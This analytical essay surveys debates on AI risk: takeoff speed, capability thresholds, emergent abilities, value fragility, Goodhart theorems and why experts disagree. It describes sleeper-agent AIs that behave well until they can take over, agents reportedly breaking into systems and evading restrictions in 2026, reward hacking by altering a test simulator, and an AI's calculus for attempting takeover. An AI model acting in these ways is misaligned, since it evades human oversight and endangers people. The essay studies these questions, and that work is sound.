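Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with the history of neural networks. For decades most of them used sigmoid functions, which are complicated and fragile. After long experience with these, researchers found that a much simpler and more robust function, max(x, 0), worked far better. Yudkowsky expects the methods available for the first critical try to be complicated and fragile too, because nobody will have had the decades of failures that lead to better ones.

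Researchers at MIRI made a longer version of the case in 2025, and put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. They argue that many of the problems of controlling a superintelligent AI don't appear in systems weak enough to be safe, so nobody can practise solving them on those systems. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching doesn't show whether they would abuse real power, and testing an AI that cannot take over has the same limitation.

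Yudkowsky argues that a slow approach doesn't remove this difficulty. He compares it to raising a dragon inside a city. Whatever the keepers learn from the harmless young dragon has to work the first time on a dragon that can burn the city down, whether it takes a day or a decade to grow up. In one of his illustrations, 24 things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. The keepers notice early signs of 12 and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise independently has a 50% chance of being harmless, the chance that all six are harmless is under 2%, but it rises to 74% if each has a 95% chance. So the conclusion depends on how likely a typical surprise is to be harmful, which the comparison doesn't establish.

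Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected on similar grounds. He argued that conditions in use always differ from conditions in testing, but a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so anyone who expects a failure has to say which difference will cause it. He agreed that one difference is especially worrying, namely that an AI working against its developers would behave well for exactly as long as misbehaving couldn't succeed. If AIs aren't doing that, he sees much less reason to expect safety methods to stop working at the moment AIs become able to take over.

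In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but disagrees that people can't learn anything from experiments and failures before it. He complains that Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on a wall in the payoff curve at the level of capability where an AI could defeat everyone else. Capability itself could rise smoothly towards that level. According to a commenter on *Continuity Assumptions*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expect that people will be able to draw smooth curves through AI progress afterwards, but don't expect those curves to be the ones with the most practical impact. Kulveit replied that he expects some jumps too, mostly in quantities nobody cares about.

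Soares also worries about a jump in capability. Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) describes the fear that intelligence is a particular thing an AI team could stumble on. Perhaps 999 training runs out of 1,000 produce a bundle of rules of thumb, and one produces a system that plans and pursues goals. That would be a jump in the ordinary sense, and there might be no slightly weaker system to practise on.

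### How fast is a fast takeoff?

A standard objection to Christiano's rule that a worse version comes first is that human intelligence seems to have appeared suddenly. Chimpanzee and human brains are very similar, and the two species diverged recently in evolutionary terms, yet only humans went to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so easy gains in intelligence could go unexploited for a long time. AI companies spend enormous sums looking for those gains and are less likely to miss a large one. The argument resembles Shah's case that thresholds are rare in heavily optimised metrics, and it has the same weakness, since nobody knows how large the remaining gains are.

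"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At today's usual rate of about 3%, doubling takes more than 20 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history.

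Christiano, the best-known gradualist, has never ruled out a fast takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate of its chance as about one in three, and in a discussion of that essay he put only 10% to 20% on the more extreme world Yudkowsky describes. He may now think a slow takeoff is less likely than not. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's list, reports a recent conversation in which Christiano gave it only a 40% chance. This report is second-hand, and the other 60% is not all for a fast takeoff, since it would have to cover every other future, including one in which output never doubles fast enough to count as a takeoff.

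That would not mean he now expects a jump. His definition depends on world output, and AI could improve smoothly for years while the economy barely responded, then quickly automate most work. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts he wishes people relied on less, partly because they have several definitions. That seems right, since two people who both expect a "slow takeoff" may be expecting quite different things.

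Continuous progress in AI could still be fast or slow, as Tom Davidson's work shows. His detailed model of AI takeoff has no jumps. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives his probabilities for how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Length of takeoff | Mental work in the world economy | AI research and development |
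|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The economy's takeoff is the faster of the two because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research first, so that it is already speeding up its own development by the time it can do a fifth of the world's mental work. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* adds that he expects significantly superhuman AI within about a year of the end of this period. The forecast is a few years old, and he calls the shortest figure especially shaky, but a one in four chance of less than a year is high for a model in which everything happens gradually.

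### When a slope is as bad as a jump

A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* asked Kulveit to imagine a new training method that takes an AI to the level of a preschool child in 24 hours and to superintelligence in the next 24. The process is continuous because the AI passes through every intermediate level, but nobody has time to learn from any of them. The commenter didn't think this was realistic. He expected something more like two years, and thought people would waste them because hard safety problems take longer than that to solve and competition would rule out a pause. He said thirty years would be a different situation.

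Kulveit answered that continuity helps even over 48 hours, because the developer decides whether to keep training. A developer with automatic monitoring could stop at around human level. Asked why a developer would have such monitoring, he suggested that an earlier, smaller AI disaster might have prompted it. He also thought AI might become frighteningly good at manipulating people before it became generally superhuman, which could make the public insist on a halt.

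Both are partly right. A developer can stop at an intermediate level only if it controls the steps and wants to stop. In the 48-hour case, the outcome depends entirely on precautions people took while the danger was still hypothetical.

The time available for a response also looks shorter than it did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In April 2026, forecasters at AI Futures Project shortened their estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to about four. Progress is equally continuous at either rate, but the difference matters for a law that takes two years to pass. By the time it took effect, AI could handle tasks about 20 times as long at the old rate and 64 times as long at the new one.

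People also disagree about how much they would get done in the time available. In the discussion that followed MIRI's 2025 article, one of its critics judged that three years of working with roughly human-level AIs would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the article, using the same curve and the same number of years, asked whether that much time would change the conclusion at all.

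The argument over the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same year had a similar structure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, and that safety concerns slow deployment wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They had found that organisations making consequential predictions about people, such as who will reoffend, mostly still use decades-old statistical methods. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis had looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They expected AI to automate AI research gradually, with no single moment at which it begins to improve itself.

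AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that its own model has no discontinuities either. It expects AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years, along a smooth but extremely steep curve. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions while hospitals were still choosing their official software. It also argues that the things that usually slow adoption hardly apply inside AI companies, which are lightly regulated and unusually good at using AI.

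Narayanan and Kapoor and AI Futures Project agree that the curve is continuous but disagree about nearly everything that follows. Their argument about security does involve a steep wall. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to rely on monitoring, auditing and ordinary cybersecurity. AI Futures Project agrees that these are valuable while AI is near human level, but illustrates the problem with relying on them for longer with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which your enemy is either Mossad or not Mossad. A good password is enough against everyone else but useless against Mossad. It argues that protection likewise works against opponents up to a certain strength and then fails almost completely. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become that kind of opponent, so for them the wall may not matter even if it exists.

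### Which capability comes first

Another reply to Kulveit is about the order in which AI capability passes certain levels, not how fast it rises. At level X, an AI could kill everyone if nobody controls it. At level Y, people and their AIs could do something that ends the danger. At level Z, people can no longer understand what the AI is thinking. The commenter read several of Yudkowsky's 43 points as claims about this order, chiefly that X comes before Y and Z before X. These claims could all be true if capability rises smoothly, so some of the 13 points on Kulveit's list may hold without a discontinuity.

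If the order of X and Y is what matters, slower progress is not always better. Suppose Y lies ten units of capability below X. If capability grows by ten units a year, people have one year in which they can protect themselves and no AI can yet kill them. At five units a year, they have two. But if X lies ten units below Y, halving the speed gives them two years of exposure instead of one. In that case, slowing down helps only if they use the extra time to change X or Y, for instance by finding protective measures that don't need a stronger AI.

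Kulveit wanted to drop the idea of a pivotal act and aim instead for a path on which no single AI ever becomes able to kill everyone, as none can today. The commenter doubted that this is realistic, because defenders would have to be ready in time for every kind of attack, including engineered plagues, tiny self-copying machines, damage to the power grid, and attempts to trick governments into nuclear war. If there were seven such threats, each with an independent 90% chance of a timely defence, the chance of having all seven defences in time would be 48%. The commenter admitted that one failure might be survivable. Defenders also have to obey laws and persuade institutions. No army is likely to give an AI full access to its nuclear weapons systems to look for weaknesses, even if that would be sensible.

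Astral Codex Ten reaches a more hopeful answer to the same question, mainly because AIs working on defence would have better working conditions than a dangerous AI. The dangerous AI would have to invent its weapons in secret while people tried to detect it and switch it off. The defensive AIs would have all the computing power, data and human help their developers could give them. With that support, a system as able as a great human scientist might be enough for defence, while an attacker working alone would need to be much more capable. The essay puts the overall risk of extinction at about 33%.

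That estimate assumes that the AIs that seem helpful really are. In the essay's pessimistic case, some of them could be "sleeper agents", which have the wrong aims but behave well until they see an opportunity. If people asked a sleeper agent to solve alignment, it would give them a convincing solution that didn't work. Much then depends on how intelligent AI is when it begins to pursue a single goal with complete consistency. According to the essay, we should expect to die if this happens at an IQ of around 150, because no helpful systems will have been strong enough to matter, but we will probably muddle through if it happens at 1,000. Nobody can place an AI on that scale, but the argument shows how two people can agree that a threshold exists and still make opposite forecasts because they disagree about where it is.

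### Jumps in test scores

Measurements published in 2022 seemed to support the people who expected jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks that small language models almost always failed and larger ones could suddenly do, such as arithmetic with several digits. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

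A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how answers were scored. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L. For a ten-digit answer, raising p from 60% to 80% lifts the score only from 0.6% to 11%, but raising it from 80% to 95% lifts the score to 60%. Giving marks only for perfect answers therefore shows almost no progress for a long time and then a steep climb, even when the share of correct digits improves steadily.

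This explains the graphs well, but it is less reassuring than the word "mirage" suggests, because some real tasks, like the strict grading, give no credit for partial success. A break-in that needs ten consecutive steps fails if any step fails, so an attacker whose reliability at each step improves steadily will go quite abruptly from harmless to dangerous.

Kulveit argued that a jump in calendar time may not be a jump in learning. MIRI's 2025 article cited the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to one. Kulveit observed that this leap looks much smaller when plotted against the effort that went into learning. Critics of MIRI added that Go was unusual, and that chess, essay writing and programming all took far longer.

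By 2026 the argument had moved on to generality, the top row of Kulveit's table. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observes that when companies spend heavily on training an AI in one skill, that skill improves much faster than the rest. It counts this as evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that the best methods for solving problems we want solved extend easily to problems we don't want solved. Another participant disagreed, saying that specialised training pushes a model only slightly past the general frontier, and that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. A third had thought the new training methods of late 2024 might generalise widely, but believed that they hadn't. They agreed that the question needed figures from inside the companies, which nobody had.

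Two recent measures of overall AI progress appear to show very different patterns. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024. A later update puts the rate at 14. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best score rose from 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026 to 30% by July, and to 62.7% by September on the setup that the foundation regards as comparable.

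The contrast shrinks if you convert the ARC-AGI-3 scores into odds, as with Coral's drone company. The odds rose about 86-fold in the roughly four months to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks. Both work out to roughly a threefold rise each month. Three scores from different models can't establish a trend, but they are what you'd expect when steadily improving systems take a single test with a narrow range of difficulty. A broad index averages many such tests, whose scores rise steeply at different times, so it hides the separate jumps much as pooling the lakes hid their separate thresholds.

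The vertical axis of each graph shows what an AI can do when asked, in a test where nobody tries to stop it, not how much harm it would cause. Harm also depends on what the AI has access to, what it is trying to do and how well other people are defended, and the same ability may strengthen the defenders. The score also depends partly on the setup used with the model. OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% on the same day with another, which used memory features designed by OpenAI.

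A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* suggested that harm could stay flat while capability rose steadily. In the commenter's example, risk follows max(x, 0), the function from Yudkowsky's metaphor, and x is now −50 and rises by one each month. For 50 months, each new model and the safety methods would seem fairly harmless. Then one model would cheat its tests and copy itself out of the company's control, even though it was no bigger an advance than its predecessors. Four years of steady capability data would look the same whether x was a month or a century away from zero.

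### The incidents of 2026

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, from about April, concludes that four years of progress had fit Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's, even though Christiano lost a bet about the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano had expected companies to train AI on many short tasks, and AI to speed up science first by working alongside people. The review objects that Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on phrases like "sufficiently powerful", so that no existing system can count as evidence against it. It argues that developers need each generation's control methods to work only for the next small step, so the methods that controlled GPT-3 don't have to work on a system many generations later. It also notes that AI agents comply when somebody changes their instructions, and that the classic failures of control had not shown up in practice.

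Over the following months OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during testing or training, some of their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems or got round restrictions on what they could reach, without authorisation. These incidents went well beyond what the review described, though they don't flatly contradict it, because none involved an AI refusing to be corrected. Both companies paused some of their training and testing. In August OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run, and in September, after an agent evaded a restriction in another run, it announced a wider pause.

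A gradualist would place these incidents in the middle of the curve, because the agents were capable enough to do real damage but not careful enough to escape notice. Kulveit had suggested in 2022 that a small disaster might persuade developers to watch their systems and stop, and two leading companies did stop for a while, even though it hurt them somewhat. The incidents are also evidence against the strongest version of the sleeper-agent story, in which AIs with the wrong aims behave well until it is too late.

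People who expect a critical threshold can accept every one of these facts. In its 2025 article, MIRI predicted that the first AIs to acquire a dangerous skill would be bad at it, and that this would falsely reassure observers. We also know only about the incidents somebody detected, and the public record would look the same if a few agents had hidden what they did. METR, which investigated the largest incident, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Their behavior is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it could take over and keep what it took.

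The pauses are harder to count as evidence for either side. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten considered how people might react if they caught a few misbehaving AIs. They might conclude that they no longer knew which AIs to trust, or that one machine had gone wrong in one odd situation and all the others were fine. The companies' response fell between the two. They took the incidents seriously enough to halt work on their most capable models, but their first repairs didn't prevent another incident within weeks of the restart. Yudkowsky asked in 2025 how many new failures people would need to see before they expected the next one. Kulveit's argument depends on warnings leading to methods that work on the next generation of AI, and so far the incidents have served as warnings but haven't led to such methods.

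## How much is lost when an AI's goals are slightly wrong

Most arguments about when AI becomes dangerous assume that its goals will be at least a little wrong. How much that matters depends on a second disputed payoff curve, which plots how good a future an AI would bring about against the distance between its goals and human values. If the curve slopes gently, an AI with roughly the right goals would produce a roughly good future, but if there is a steep wall near zero distance, nearly right goals could be almost as bad as random ones.

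Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* defends the second view. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail. "A single blow and all value shatters," he wrote, though he added that only some blows would do this.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind that had almost every human value but never tired of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. He argues that superintelligence alone wouldn't make it bored, because human boredom is a quirk of evolution. A machine that maximises some goal needs to explore only until it finds a good enough option, which it can then repeat for ever, and it would have no motive to regain the missing value. A different mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so that it feels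 it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about futures in which humanity survives, and suggests treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. Suppose there are ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If the value were their average, dropping one factor from 1 to 0 would lower it by only 0.1, but if it is their product, a single zero makes it zero, and even ten scores of 0.9 give only about 0.35.

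Their conclusion depends partly on the scale of the vertical axis, which measures each future against the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people might score close to zero on that scale, because a civilisation that filled the galaxy could be billions of times larger. Someone who compared the same world with today's would think things had gone extremely well.

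A narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for those few.

### Missing pieces and small errors

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) asks exactly how complex and fragile human value is, and doubts that small errors would ruin everything. Yudkowsky's examples each delete a whole component of human values, which she compares to a child drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose. Programs that learn from photographs make different kinds of mistakes, and the faces they generate almost always have noses. She expects an AI that learns human values from many examples to come similarly close. She also can't think of a disastrous set of values that a well-trained AI might plausibly end up with. It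 might value satisfaction slightly more than joy, for instance, but that doesn't sound like it would destroy everything good.

Grace also questions whether an AI's goals have to match human values exactly. People differ in their values, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI whose goals fell within it would be no worse, on average, than some other human deciding the future. Nobody knows how far outside that range is still close enough. The AI's first goals may not be permanent, either. If AI gains influence gradually, people may be able to correct its goals faster than its influence grows, much as laws and social pressure restrain companies with bad aims.

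She acknowledges two reasons the distance might be large. Training examples are limited, so what the AI learns will not match human values exactly. An AI might also be a sleeper agent, whose real goals could be almost anything.

Another weakness of the comparison with faces is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an AI pursuing a learned goal looks for whatever scores highest. Searching for the image that a face detector rates highest can produce a pattern that nobody would recognise as a face. One of Grace's readers made this objection, arguing that any maximiser would find and exploit the bugs in its model of human morality.

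### How hard the AI pursues the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thought that Grace and her critics were arguing about a curve they hadn't defined. Fragility measures how sensitive an outcome is to a disturbance, so it depends on what is disturbed and on the process that turns goals into outcomes. Someone who imagines a single all-powerful maximiser will call value fragile, while someone who expects the same error in the goals but imagines many limited AIs under human supervision will disagree. A milder system, such as one that picks at random from the best 1% of its options, might do well with a goal that would be disastrous in a maximiser.

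A small example shows why the process matters. Suppose an AI scores plans by their worth, which runs from 0 to 100. It scores ordinary plans correctly, and their worth is spread evenly over that range. But one plan in a million is worth nothing and scores 1,000 because of a mistake in the scoring. The AI examines a random sample of plans and carries out the one that scores highest.

| Plans examined | Chance that they include a flawed plan | Average worth of the chosen plan |
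|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.8 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 90 |
| 1 million | 63% | 37 |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | below 0.01 |

The same scoring mistake is present in every row, but it is harmless when the AI examines ten plans and ruinous when it examines ten million. Results improve as the AI examines more plans, up to about a thousand. Later there is a wall, where the average worth falls from 90 to 10 as the number of plans grows about 22-fold.

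Turner also noted that if the score of every plan is within ε of its true worth, choosing the highest-scoring plan loses at most 2ε compared with the best plan. The best plan's score can be too low by at most ε, the chosen plan scores at least as high, and its score can be too high by at most ε. With errors of up to one point, even a perfect search loses at most two. This limit depends on the largest error. In the table the average error is only 0.001 points, but the largest is 1,000, and a strong search finds it. Grace's faces are evidence about typical errors and Yudkowsky's examples are about the largest ones, so they could both be right about the same AI.

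John Wentworth replied to Turner that people can study fragility without assuming a particular AI scenario, as long as they say how they measure distance. Two goals that seem similar to a person may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world. He sketched how this might work near the best possible world, where moving a distance d in some direction loses about ½λd², and λ is large for changes that people care about a lot. If d is 3, the loss is 0.09 points when λ is 0.02, but 90 points when λ is 20. The directions open to the AI depend on what it can change.

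Turner and Wentworth largely agreed by the end, though Turner wasn't sure there were good theorems to find. Wentworth's approach makes the question precise. But a measure of distance that accounts for how much people care about each direction already contains much of the answer, and someone still has to find out in which directions a real AI's goals are wrong.

### Errors with light and heavy tails

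Researchers have now proved theorems about some narrower versions of the question. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

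Developers usually try to limit this problem by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after this training. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as formerly rare answers become common.

Write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true worth of an answer and X is the error. If the error has a heavy tail, which here means one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the penalty can fail completely. The proof has three steps:

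1. Pick a very high score t, and train the chatbot to give answers scoring above t with probability c/t, where c is a constant.
2. These answers add at least about c to the average score, because t × c/t = c.
3. They add roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability has increased to the KL divergence. With a heavy tail, this shrinks towards zero as t rises.

For example, if c = 10 and the scores follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3, raising t from 1,000 to a million leaves the gain in average score at about 15 points but cuts the divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003. If the scores instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the same procedure gains 10 points and the divergence stays near 10, however large t becomes.

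When the error is heavy-tailed, a chatbot can reach any average score while staying almost identical to the original model. If true worth is light-tailed, a chatbot that close to the original can't be much better than it, so nearly all the extra score is error. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since the chatbot ends up about as useful as before, whereas the flawed plans in the table were worth nothing.

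Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true worth without limit if error and worth are independent, both have light tails, and worth has no upper limit. Similar results hold, under slightly stricter conditions, for a system that discards answers scoring below a rising threshold. For example, if error and worth follow bell curves with the same spread, half of each extra point of score is, on average, true worth.

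The independence assumption is essential, and they say it seems false in practice. In their counterexample, worth follows a bell curve. The scores of very good and very bad answers are exactly right, but the scores of mediocre answers have widely spread errors that average zero. No tail is heavy, but the highest scores go to overrated mediocre answers, so selecting for high scores eventually returns average worth to where it started.

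To see which kind of tail occurs in practice, they tested two fairly small open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some from a chatbot. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, though one set of results on random text was ambiguous. They also used a program to search for strings of text with unusually high scores. A chatbot that used the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points, far less than it could gain by selecting good answers in the ordinary way.

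This is decent evidence that these two models have light tails in the region the search could reach. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and light-tailed scores don't guarantee that errors are harmless. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that true quality falls when training pushes too hard against a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because error and worth are not independent.

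Developers could also cap the scores, which removes the heavy tail. That is safe for some tasks, but a share-trading AI with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe goal must contain. In their model, a designer gives the AI a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. The AI then learns how its environment works and chooses the best plan for that goal.

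One example is an AI that manages the software for a power grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. The designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but there may be far too many to forbid in advance.

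The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no information about the world or the designer's wishes, as an untrained robot does when it falls over and lies there. The second is the value of competently pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. In the cases the paper has in mind, this second value is close to zero because a superintelligence with a random goal would rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two baselines.

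Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's wishes that a safe goal must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here v is the safety threshold and q is slightly above the value of pursuing a random goal. Each outcome has some chance of being achievable by the AI, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these chances. It appears because the designer sets the goal before knowing which outcomes will be possible. If each safe outcome has a one in a million chance of being achievable, the designer has to identify about a million of them in the goal before the AI can expect to achieve one.

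When v is 0.5 and q is 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. The designer then needs at least 4 million bits (half a megabyte, a trivial amount) if p is one in a million, and at least 500 gigabytes if p is one in a trillion. The theorem is therefore alarming only for some values of p and q, and nobody has measured either.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. But the formula measures the information needed to identify a safe outcome, which is only about ten bits if one outcome in a thousand is safe. That amount would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were extremely rare, which is close to assuming from the start that value is fragile.

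The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so the AI can't learn anything about one outcome from a similar one. This rules out the kind of learning Grace's argument relies on. A second theorem lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. The paper argues that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable together or not at all. But if a million similar outcomes each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, at least one would be achievable 63% of the time, and the minimum information would fall by a factor of more than 600,000.

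A third result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that limiting the AI can make a poor goal useful. However little information the designer provides, some goal pursued with some limited strength does better than the safe but useless baseline. In the table of plans, results likewise improve and then collapse. The theorem doesn't locate the peak, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

The model leaves out the possibility that designers keep correcting the goal while the AI works, which Marklund and colleagues consider a promising remedy. It also leaves out systems that stop learning before people use them and don't explicitly maximise anything. Many current systems are like this, and whether they behave as if they were maximising something is an open question.

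### After a takeover and before one

An AI that would create a worthless future if it took over might still have no reason to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith therefore separates the value of the world after a takeover from the AI's incentive to attempt one. Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about the first.

If a takeover would be very easy, fragility makes little difference to an AI's incentive to attempt one. An AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a world run by humans might still take over for the last 1%. Even an AI with excellent values could have a reason to do so, unless those values included an objection to seizing power.

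Fragility matters more to an AI's incentive to take over when the attempt might fail, because the AI may regard a future shaped by human values as nearly worthless, just as people would regard the AI's future. Suppose the AI has no scruples and values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values the human future at 99, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. If it values the human future at 5, a 6% chance is enough. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power could reduce this conflict. If a promised share raised the human future's value to the AI to 40, the AI would need a chance above 40%.

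He also worries that the standard example, an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, makes the curve look steeper than it is, because that goal is nowhere near human values. A fairer test would be an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to pursue its goals before the result was terrible.

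Many people expect less danger if several AIs with different goals share power. Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument for this and would like to see one. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, they might fill the universe with both.

### Evidence from current models

Experiments can measure parts of this curve. Developers can estimate the typical error by comparing a model's judgements with people's on unfamiliar cases. They can also train a model harder and harder against the same reward model and see when independent human ratings start to fall, which would locate the peak for one model and one training method. The result would be useful evidence against the view that the slightest error is always ruinous, and against the view that errors never matter.

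In the largest of the 2026 incidents, agents did damage that weaker agents could not have done. If METR is right about the motive, they did it because they were interested in how a test was scored.

Rare errors are much harder to measure. In the table of plans, a developer who checked 1,000 plans would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. The developer would need to check about three million plans to have a 95% chance of finding a flawed one. A stronger AI may search through far more plans than its developers can check. Safe results from weaker searches are therefore poor evidence about stronger ones, unless developers have a separate reason to think no large errors exist.

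The vertical axis, the value of the outcome, is even harder to measure. Human raters can't judge a civilisation that an AI has spent centuries optimising the way they judge an answer they have just read. Some of the disagreement is also moral. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a world of a hundred billion happy people could have lost most of its potential value, and no experiment on a language model could show whether they are right.

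## Whether beliefs about curves explain the disagreement

Many people who expect steep walls also give high estimates of the risk from AI. This would happen if beliefs about curves caused the estimates, but it would also happen if people became frightened first and came to expect steep walls afterwards, or if something else, such as a taste for abstract argument, led to both. To show that beliefs about curves cause the different estimates, researchers would have to measure the two separately and find that changing a person's belief about the curve changes their risk estimate.

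Kulveit based his claim on his experience of debates, and no published survey seems to have asked people about their curves directly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes fairly close. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster tended to expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and to think that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and were more worried.

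None of the nine statements mentions thresholds. The closest is the one about turning AIs off, because anyone who agrees that this will "always" be possible is denying that human control fails beyond some level of capability. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. But people's answers also depend on their beliefs about an AI's goals, specifically whether it would want to resist. The sample was also small, as only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

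Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read, then asked for the ratings again. Random assignment is a good way to find causes, but the study had no statement about curves, so it couldn't test whether beliefs about them cause the disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast into differences over definitions, facts, causes and morals. A difference over a payoff curve could count as one over facts or causes, so those categories wouldn't isolate it either.

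### Two months of structured argument

The most detailed evidence comes from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. The other eleven were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

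The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring.

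Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two groups hadn't engaged with each other properly. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well.

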